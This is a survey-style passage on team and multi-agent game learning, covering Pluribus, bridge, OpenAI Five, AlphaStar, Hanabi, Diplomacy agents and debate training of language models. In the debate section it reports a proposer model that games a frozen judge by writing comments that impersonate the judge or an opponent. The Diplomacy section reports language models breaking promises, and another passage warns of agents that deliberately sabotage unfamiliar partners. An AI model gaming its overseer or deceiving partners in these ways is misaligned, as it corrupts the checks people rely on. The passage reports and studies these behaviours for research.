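Self-play can produce excellent poker without a guarantee of convergence. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned a basic strategy by playing against itself with a form of CFR, then improved its decisions during play by searching ahead. No theorem guarantees that this process reaches an equilibrium with six players. In 2020, Farina and colleagues called multiplayer hold'em the only superhuman milestone in games outside the two-player zero-sum setting.

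Pluribus is weak evidence about teams because everyone at the table plays for themselves. Its winnings show it was better than those professionals, but they don't measure how much it would lose to opponents who work together. The exact values for three-rank Leduc from 2020 show that such losses can be substantial. Averaged over the three seats, two perfect colluders win 0.30 chips per hand from a lone opponent who also plays perfectly. If all three players used the same strategy without colluding, each would break even over the three seats.

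### Bridge

Bridge is a real game between two teams of two, in which each player holds 13 of the 52 cards. In the auction, the teams bid for the right to choose the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of tricks. One member of the winning team, the declarer, then plays both of that team's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table. The auction is therefore two against two, but in the card play two defenders face one declarer.

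During the auction, partners can legally tell each other about their cards only through their bids. They therefore agree on conventions, which give certain bids special meanings. For example, after an opening bid of one no-trump, a partner who replies two clubs is usually asking whether the opener has four hearts or four spades. The rules entitle opponents to know these agreements.

A TMECor assumes that the opponents know the team's overall strategy but not the result of the hidden draw, so disclosing the strategy doesn't hurt the team. A partnership that secretly tossed a coin to choose between two meanings of a bid would break the disclosure rule, because its opponents wouldn't know which meaning applied. Players may still randomize their own bids, as long as their partner knows no more about the randomization than the opponents do. The TMECor value of bridge could therefore be higher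 than any legal partnership can achieve.

Nobody can currently compute that value. A bridge player can hold any of about 635 billion hands, compared with 1,326 in Texas hold'em, so researchers have to judge programs by playing them against each other.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports such matches for bridge programs developed with the help of language models. Both members of a partnership ran the same program. A version that chose its actions by learned rules alone played against one that also searched ahead. Averaged over five development runs, the version with search won 60% of matches at the smallest search budget and 72.5% at eight times that budget. Its win rate fell to 66.5% when the budget was doubled again, but results varied enough between runs that the drop may be noise.

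In one of the five runs, the bidding rules rewarded higher bids in a suit without limit. The program kept raising its bids until it had bid to win all 13 tricks, then failed to win them. The version with search still beat the version without it in 77.5% to 85% of matches, by more than 3,000 points per deal, but it lost to WBridge5, an established bridge program, by more than 5,000 points per deal. Both versions had the same faulty bidding rules, so the matches between them did not show how badly the program would do against an outside opponent.

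## Experiments in team video games and other multi-agent benchmarks

Solvers can compute the best possible reply to a strategy in small poker games, but nobody can do this in a team video game. Researchers have mostly judged agents in these games by their results against people and other programs. Large training runs have produced teams that beat world champions, but the best-known of these teams was still far from equilibrium when its training stopped.

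### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI spent ten months, up to April 2019, training a system called OpenAI Five to play a version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest version of the system played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. Playing older versions guarded against "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle strategies that its latest opponent no longer uses.

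A copy of the same network controlled each hero. A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, determined how much of a hero's reward came from its own successes and how much from the team's. If hero $i$ earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0$, that hero keeps the full 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, it gets 0.76 and the others get 0.06 each, and with $\tau = 1$, all five get 0.2. Only $\tau = 1$ gives teammates identical payoffs, as a two-team zero-sum game requires. Lower values make it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions earned reward. In small test runs, $\tau = 0$ worked best at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected $\tau = 1$ to work best later, but these runs covered only early training.

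OpenAI Five avoided much of the difficulty of learning as a team because it was closer to one controller than to five separate learners. Teammates in Dota 2 see nearly the same things, and their networks shared all their weights and pooled some of their observations. Even so, at one stage all five heroes stayed in a single lane of the map, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers began assigning heroes to lanes and penalizing them for leaving, although a later test suggested that this made little difference.

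In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against teams from the public and won 99.4% of them. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of these games, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five. Without them, its win rate is still about 99%.

### What a win rate leaves out

OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its code. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

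A win rate is an average over the opponents that a team happened to meet, while exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. Let $f(x,y)$ be the probability that team $x$ beats team $y$, let $D$ be the distribution of opponents in the test, and let $v$ be the value of the game when each team has a hidden shared draw. Then the win rate and the exploitability are

$$W(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\, f(x,y), \qquad e(x) = v - \min_y f(x,y).$$

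If teams alternate sides and get their heroes at random, neither has an advantage, so $v = 1/2$. OpenAI Five won less than 2% of its games against Rerun, so its exploitability was above 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, although hardly any human team could beat it. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, so it probably hadn't reached an equilibrium either.

Public matches can't reveal such a weakness unless somebody finds it. DeepMind tried more directly to find one, with agents that played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together. For each game, the system picked teammates and opponents of similar skill from this population, so no agent could rely on the habits of one partner.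 It periodically replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

In tests with two players per side, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other freely, then practised against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours they were winning only 25% of games and drawing about 6%. The testers were looking for a joint reply, which is the right way to search for a team's weaknesses. But because they never won more games than they lost, their results establish no lower bound on exploitability above zero, and an opponent trained over many thousands of games might have found more weaknesses.

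### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind's AlphaStar made the search for weaknesses part of training. It played StarCraft II one against one, so it had no teammates to coordinate with, but self-play in that game can go round in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced plain self-play with a league of twelve learning agents:

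- Three main agents trained against themselves and every past player in the league, meeting the players that beat them most often.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Training reset the exploiters from time to time so that they would find new attacks. After 44 days, the main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play also produced a high rating, but its agents were more likely to lose the ability to beat their past versions.

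The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. That reading is reasonable only if the exploiters were strong enough, since an attack may fail simply because the attacker had too little training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's took more than ten days per round, and with fewer steps they could hardly catch up with the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that AlphaStar's anonymous matches against humans don't directly measure how well it would hold up against an opponent who could play it repeatedly.

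### A trap for team self-play

In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) constructed a game in which self-play almost always produces a team that another team can exploit. Each of two teams has $N$ players, who choose 0 or 1. If both teams have at least one 1, the team with more 1s wins the difference between the two counts. A team whose members all choose 0 beats any team that has a 1, winning $C$ if the opponents all choose 1 and otherwise $\varepsilon$ for each opponent who chooses 1. $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $C$, and $C$ is much smaller than $N$.

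It is a Nash equilibrium for everybody on both teams to choose 1, because a player who switches alone loses their team a point. But a team whose members all switched together would win $C$.

A small case shows how learners end up there. Suppose each side has five players, $C = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and every player starts out equally likely to choose 0 or 1. A player's four teammates all choose 0 in only one round in 16 on average. In the other rounds, choosing 1 usually earns the team a point, so over all rounds it is worth 0.79 more on average than choosing 0. Every player therefore shifts towards 1, which makes it even rarer for teammates to all choose 0. If all ten players start with the same probability of choosing 0 and follow their gradients, they reach the good outcome only if that probability is above about 89%. Against opponents who always choose 1, the threshold falls to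 about 61%, which is still too high for players who start at 50%.

Xu and colleagues prove two results for a broad family of learning rules, including multiplicative weights and counterfactual regret minimization. When self-play starts from a random point, the probability that it fails to reach the good equilibrium approaches 1 exponentially fast as the teams grow. Training against a frozen opponent can reach that equilibrium from more starting points.

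In Xu and colleagues' team version of rock-paper-scissors, two partners play Rock if both choose 0, Scissors if both choose 1, and Paper if they differ. (The rules printed in the paper swap Paper and Scissors, but its analysis requires this version.) Self-play got stuck on Scissors. If one partner switches alone, the team plays Paper and loses to Scissors, so both must switch together to reach Rock, which wins. The best strategy is to play all three equally often, which requires both partners to choose 0 a third of the time and both to choose 1 a third of the time. Partners who randomize separately can't do this, because if the two matching outcomes are equally likely, each happens at most a quarter of the time. The equilibrium they call a global Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium (TMECor).

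### Fictitious cross-play in battles and football

Their remedy, fictitious cross-play, trains a main team against counter teams similar to AlphaStar's exploiters. The main team plays itself in about 20% of its training games and plays frozen copies of its past versions and of the counter teams in the rest. Each counter team starts from scratch or from an early checkpoint and learns to beat frozen past versions of the main team. Once a counter team discovers a joint switch such as Rock, the main team has to learn to deal with it.

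Xu and colleagues tested the method in a grid battle between two teams of three, where killing an opponent is worth 10 points. They ran every method three times and estimated exploitability by training new teams to beat each trained team.

| Training method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Neural replicator dynamics | 26.72 | 1143 |
| PSRO, uniform mixture | 24.63 | 1495 |
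| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Online double oracle | 21.76 | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
| Fictitious cross-play | 10.62 | 1832 |

The self-play team stayed at the edge of the map and attacked toward its opponents but never advanced. A member who advanced alone would face three enemies, so no member could help the team by changing only its own play, although a joint attack could have won.

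In this experiment, the ratings put all seven methods in the same order as the estimated exploitability. But a rating only compares the methods with each other. The top-rated team still had an exploitability of at least 10.62, and a better attacker might have raised that figure.

The same method also learned eleven-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. It won more than 94% of games against both the hardest built-in opponent and Tikick, a program trained partly by imitation, with an average goal difference of at least 2.7 against each. Teams trained specifically against the hardest built-in opponent beat it by 3.15 goals on average. Xu and colleagues considered the game too complex to estimate exploitability, so they reported only win rates and goal differences against a few fixed opponents.

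### Team-PSRO

McAleer, Farina and colleagues published a similar idea the same year in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*. In Team-PSRO, the team version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each side keeps a list of complete team plans. A variant also recombines members from different plans, so ten plans for a team of two give 100 possible pairs.

With exact best responses, both versions of Team-PSRO needed fewer rounds than fictitious team play in four-player Kuhn poker and a small game of Liar's Dice. But McAleer and colleagues report that progress in Kuhn poker stalled, even though the method is guaranteed to finish eventually. In a four-player version of Google Research Football, they trained neural networks as approximate best responses. Team-PSRO had higher ratings than self-play and a better goal difference against the built-in opponent, and recombining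 team members improved the results further.

Each round of Team-PSRO also measures how much the new best responses gain. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is only a lower bound on exploitability.

Later results show how much performance depends on the learning method used to train best responses. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) introduces H-PSRO, a variant for teams whose members differ. In matches on its project page, Team-PSRO won 95% of games against a team trained with MAPPO, the method McAleer and colleagues had used for their best responses. It won only 20% against a team trained with MAT and 10% against one trained with HAPPO, while H-PSRO won 59% and 85% against the same teams. Tests against MAPPO alone would therefore have overstated Team-PSRO's strength.

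### Conventions that separate runs don't share

Teammates who train together can also learn to depend on each other's habits. Researchers often study this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with no opposing team. Players see everybody's cards except their own and rely on hints from their partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who says that a card is green. If the two players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Self-play can attach such extra meanings to any hint, and they vary unpredictably between training runs. To find out how well agents can do without conventions, Hu and colleagues trained agents that drew no conclusions from their partner's choice of hint. These agents scored 20.92 out of 25.

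*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that runs of the same learning method could reach similar final scores with very different conventions. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 runs on a tiny version of Hanabi also produced incompatible conventions.

Agents are usually tested with cross-play, which pairs players from separate runs. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes between partners trained with the same algorithm and partners trained with different ones. Agents can play well with the first kind of partner but badly with the second. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), five separately trained agents scored about as well with each other as with themselves. When paired with programs that followed hand-written rules, the best of the five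 averaged 4.67 points, while those programs averaged 10.39 among themselves.

### Where cooperative benchmarks stand in 2026

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) made it easier to test Hanabi agents with human-like partners, which were trained on more than 100,000 games between people. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported large gains on two other benchmarks, the kitchen game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked language models to write programs that would cooperate with independently written partners. The models could revise their programs after self-play games but never saw those partners. The scores below are for two-player teams, and cross-play means pairing agents from separate runs of the same method.

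| Game | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple grounded-coordination layout | Self-play training | 154 | −55 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, wide test-time layout | Self-play training | 194 | −30 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | Independent learners | 7.5 | 1.6 |
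| | GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Shared training data may have led the models to similar conventions, but they probably hadn't memorized solutions, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts when Chirra and colleagues asked it to.

In Hanabi, the models' programs scored lower than the best earlier methods in self-play and when paired with programs from other runs. Once the models had a written description of human conventions, their programs scored higher than those methods when paired with a bot that follows the conventions. Using such a program to guide self-play training raised the self-play and between-run scores to the level of the best earlier methods. These results show that separately developed partners can coordinate, but they do not show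 that such a team would be hard to exploit, because none of these games has an opposing team.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix lists the result of every pairing between runs. In a two-team game, the pairings can either mix teammates from different runs or set complete teams against each other.

Teammates from different training runs can score badly together even when each run succeeded. For example, if two partners win by matching coins, they might learn to play heads in one run and tails in another. Both runs have found an optimal equilibrium, but a pair with one partner from each run never wins. Low scores can also exaggerate how different two strategies are. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) warns that agents trained to score badly with outsiders may learn to recognize an unfamiliar partner and deliberately sabotage the game, even if their conventions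 are otherwise much the same.

A matrix of win rates between complete teams gives more information about exploitability. If team $i$ beats team $j$ with probability $M_{ij}$ in a symmetric game, the exploitability of team $j$ is at least $M_{ij} - 1/2$. So a single lopsided result, like Rerun's against OpenAI Five, shows that the losing team isn't playing a TMECor strategy.

Evenly matched results between self-play runs show much less, because the runs may share a weakness. If ten self-play runs of team rock-paper-scissors all settle on Scissors, every match between them is a draw, but a team that played Rock would beat all ten. Adding more self-play runs to the matrix wouldn't reveal this if they settled on Scissors too. Researchers would have to train a new team specifically to beat them, with a method that lets both partners switch to Rock together.

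## Experiments in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, can form alliances but don't have to honour them. They compete for 34 supply centres, which let them build armies and fleets, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit attacking alone can't dislodge a defender, so it needs support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. Neighbours therefore gain by cooperating until one of them expects to gain more by betrayal. Players negotiate in private before each turn, except in the "no-press" version, where they can signal only through their moves.

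This isn't a two-team zero-sum game, because each player has its own score and the sides keep changing. Many games end in a draw, and researchers then usually give player $i$ a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is its number of supply centres. The scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%. But the minimax theorem needs two players. With seven, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against opponents who play a different equilibrium. Diplomacy is still useful for studying teams because it shows what happens when agents trained by self-play have to cooperate with strangers.

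### Learning without human data

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) introduced DipNet, the first neural network for the no-press game. It was trained to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) introduced DORA, an attempt to train an agent without human games. DORA learns to estimate how good a position is and which orders are worth considering. On each turn it computes an approximate equilibrium among those orders and searches for better ones by altering those it has.

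They first trained DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and rules. Five of the best human players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it. DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of games. A simpler training method produced an opponent that won only 77%, so using that method alone would have understated DORA's weakness.

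In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. They compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that imitates humans and then searches one turn ahead, and with an agent that began from human play and improved through self-play.

| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
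| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% among copies of the other. If DORA were simply the better player, it should have done well among SearchBots. Two runs of DORA also did badly against each other, although only their random starting points differed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably learned a different equilibrium. The seven-player version of DORA used smaller networks to save computing time, and this weaker training may explain part of its poor score among SearchBots, but it can't easily explain why SearchBot did so much worse among DORAs.

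### How runs settle on different equilibria

Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy unit, and both benefit equally if they dislodge it. One must attack while the other supports. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. Let the allies attack with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They succeed with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Raising $p$ changes this at the rate $1-2q$, so the first player should attack more often if the second attacks less than half the time. The difference $p-q$ then grows exponentially under gradient learning. If the first player starts at 51% and the second at 50%, the first ends up always attacking and the second always supporting. If the starting values are reversed, so are the roles.

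It works equally well for either ally to attack while the other supports, but if the allies come from training runs that settled this differently, they will both attack or both support. If a game contains ten such choices and each run settles them at random, two runs will agree on all ten about one time in a thousand. Human players have their own conventions, and training an agent without any human games gives it no incentive to learn them.

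Starting from human play delays this problem but doesn't remove it. With more self-play, the agents still became worse partners for human-like players. The agent that started from human play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. A variant that also let self-play change which orders the agent considered during training games scored 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

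### Searching close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a way to improve on human play without drifting far from it. Their method, piKL, predicts each turn by assuming that player $i$ maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff when it uses strategy $\pi_i$ and the others use $\pi_{-i}$. The anchor $\tau_i$ is a network's prediction of what a human would do, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. With the other players' strategies fixed, the player does best by choosing each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected payoff.

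For example, suppose humans choose a move only 10% of the time, although it is worth 0.1 more than the alternative. The method chooses it 11% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 23% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and more than 99.9% with $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty therefore mostly matters when several moves are about equally good, such as when allies must decide which of them attacks.

Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL stays near the anchor in any game, but their proof that it comes near a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. Diplomacy has seven players, so the case for using piKL there is experimental. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. In a mixed pool of eight agents, a version with $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged a score of 32.9%, against 31.3% for a similar search without an anchor.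 Each score has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The contrast with DORA, which learned by self-play without an anchor, was clearer. DORA's preferred order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time.

### Diplodocus among human players

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea in self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn it chooses its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it predicts that others will play much like humans but is almost free to play its own best reply.

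Four agents played 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans. The humans knew that an AI was playing, but not which power it controlled. Organizers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Training held the players closer to human behaviour for the "High" version of Diplodocus than for the other version. BRBot learned to exploit a fixed imitation of human play. The ranks below are by rating, among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

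| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. But in a larger test among other programs, Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA in the human tournament is unlikely to be due to chance.

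Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while another called its strength "exceptional". All three thought DORA was poor, and one said it seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do.

The anchor still allowed moves that humans would avoid. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against a Diplodocus-controlled Italy that entered an Austrian home centre early in the game. Players of the no-press game would often take this as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in a very strong position.

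### Adding negotiation

Language makes the problem of incompatible conventions worse, because nothing steers agents that invent their own signals toward English. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, an agent for the full game, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained its language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

Cicero's planner uses a form of piKL in which the anchor also depends on the conversation. It picks a move for Cicero and a desired move for the other player, and the language model writes a message that fits both. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet. If England replies with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England asks it to abandon two positions it needs for defence, Cicero keeps its armies where they are. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's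 draft messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. We can't compare its score directly with Diplodocus's, because the two faced different opponents and played different forms of the game.

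The league also doesn't show how much of this success came from negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) studied this in about two dozen games between Cicero and humans, totaling more than 200 player-hours. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was limited at deception and persuasion, and the paper attributes its wins to strategy. This fits Cicero's design, which accounted for a message's effect on the current turn but not its possible effect on a relationship over the whole game. Cicero could still coordinate with its allies because it spoke a language they understood, even if it seldom changed their minds.

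### Language models as players

Newer agents start from general language models. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one for the no-press game on choices computed with piKL, using DipNet as the human anchor. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, so it doesn't have to choose among a huge number of combinations. In games with one agent against six copies of another, the average scores were 23.0% for DipLLM, 20.8% for Cicero and 5.7% for DORA, all without search during play. The researchers estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

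The unit-by-unit model scored 9.9% against six copies of DipNet before fine-tuning and 29.4% afterwards, so general knowledge from pretraining was evidently not enough. The tests involved only other programs, several of which learned from human games, so they don't establish how well DipLLM would cooperate with people.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested language models in the full game without specially training them. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds up years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, at 29.4.

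Across eight games per model, the four models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Some of these broken promises were not betrayals, because the automated judges counted failures to act and the models often wrote invalid orders, especially for support. Three of the four models broke promises of support more often than any other kind. The judges agreed with one another only moderately.

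Negotiation may also have held back o3, the strongest player. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 without messages but by only 0.65 with them, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies, but they didn't test this directly.

Work in 2026 has moved to related games. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players with secret objectives made private deals that they could break. Humans were less reliable partners than language models and bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. Prompts based on these differences raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points for supply centres that they don't spend on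 units. One player's gain need not be another's loss, so the game is even further from a two-team contest.

### What carries over to fixed teams

Members of a fixed team with a common payoff never have to decide when to betray each other, so we can learn little about them from how often Diplomacy players break promises or how well they choose allies. DORA and SearchBot both fell below an equal share in Diplomacy, but two opposing teams in a zero-sum game cannot both do worse than the value of the game.

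Equilibrium selection does matter within a team. In the attack example, the two allies share a payoff, and the only difficulty is that separate training runs assign the roles differently. Teammates that trained together avoid this problem unless a developer replaces one of them with a model from another run or with a person.

A shared anchor could make such replacements safer. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same approach to the cooperative card game Hanabi, where keeping the anchor fixed stopped agents from drifting away from human conventions. But an anchor can also preserve habits that an opposing team can easily exploit. Diplodocus suggests a compromise in which an agent expects familiar behaviour from its partners but chooses its own moves more freely. None of these experiments tested that compromise in a game between two fixed teams.

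Bakhtin and colleagues treated Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player game because teammates share all their information. But even when nobody has private information, teammates who learn separately can miss an improvement that requires them to change their actions together. This happens in the game where self-play teams end up with every member choosing 1.

Signs that DORA would cooperate badly with others appeared when one copy played with six agents it had not trained with, but not when it played against itself. The equivalent test for a team is to replace one member with a model from another training run while keeping the opponents the same.

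## Experiments that train language models to debate

Accuracy can fall in debate training because the debaters haven't converged, or because they have converged to strategies that exploit the judge's errors. A better learning rule would help only if they haven't converged. Published runs contain plenty of evidence that debaters exploit judges. None clearly shows cycling, but tests for it have been limited.

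### Self-play on short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so training could teach the model how to argue but not which answer to choose.

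In each of two training rounds, the model debated itself and produced two alternative speeches at each of one side's turns. It then learned to prefer the speech that made the judge more confident in that side. In a tournament between checkpoints, the model won 31% of debates before self-play and 67% after. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but it showed no such trend when a model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent.

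The debaters' skills also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the models trained without an opponent. This suggests the debaters weren't just exploiting quirks of the judge they trained with, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

We can't learn much about convergence from this experiment. In each round the model trained on a fixed set of recorded debates, so its opponent couldn't respond to what it was learning. Cycling requires both sides to keep reacting to each other, and they had little opportunity to do that in two rounds.

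### The Google DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind simultaneously trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as proposer and critic on mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

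| Source of the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. That percentage is uncertain, partly because only one run used correct answers. The figure would have been 37% if that run's peak had been a point higher, and 57% if it had been a point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak really is higher with a critic, but concede that this is overconfident because attempts at the same problem aren't independent.

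The difference after the peak is more important. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The proposer learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a run that holds its accuracy is much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

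The decline without a critic came from the proposer getting better at exploiting the judge, not from a failure to converge. The proposer was the only learner, the judge was frozen, and the reward went up as it was supposed to.

Training with a critic took longer to reach its peak. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. In matching pennies, the same cut would shrink the outward drift per step to a sixteenth of its earlier size but not stop it, so a run that looks stable at the lower rate could still be drifting.

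The runs did reach similar results from different starting behaviour. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution, but both groups ended up attacking nearly everything. Proposers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. In the coordination games described earlier, the outcome depended heavily on where the players started. These runs show no sign of that, but a different prompt is a fairly mild change to the starting point, and every run started from the same weights.

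### Comparing nearby checkpoints

Kenton and colleagues used a training run that limited critiques to 100 words for their cross-play test. They paired the proposer with critics from the same point in training, or from a point 5% of the run earlier or later.

Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, which suggests that the proposer was improving. Later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first 25% of training. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Accuracy on the validation problems also levelled off at around 40%.

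Over a short stretch of training, however, cycling can look like progress. Suppose two players circle the equilibrium of matching pennies, with each one's probability of heads swinging between 20% and 80%. Each player then tends to beat opponents from slightly earlier and lose to opponents from slightly later. Against an opponent that is a fraction $\delta$ of a full turn ahead, a player's average win rate is

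$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 0.09\,\sin(2\pi\delta).$$

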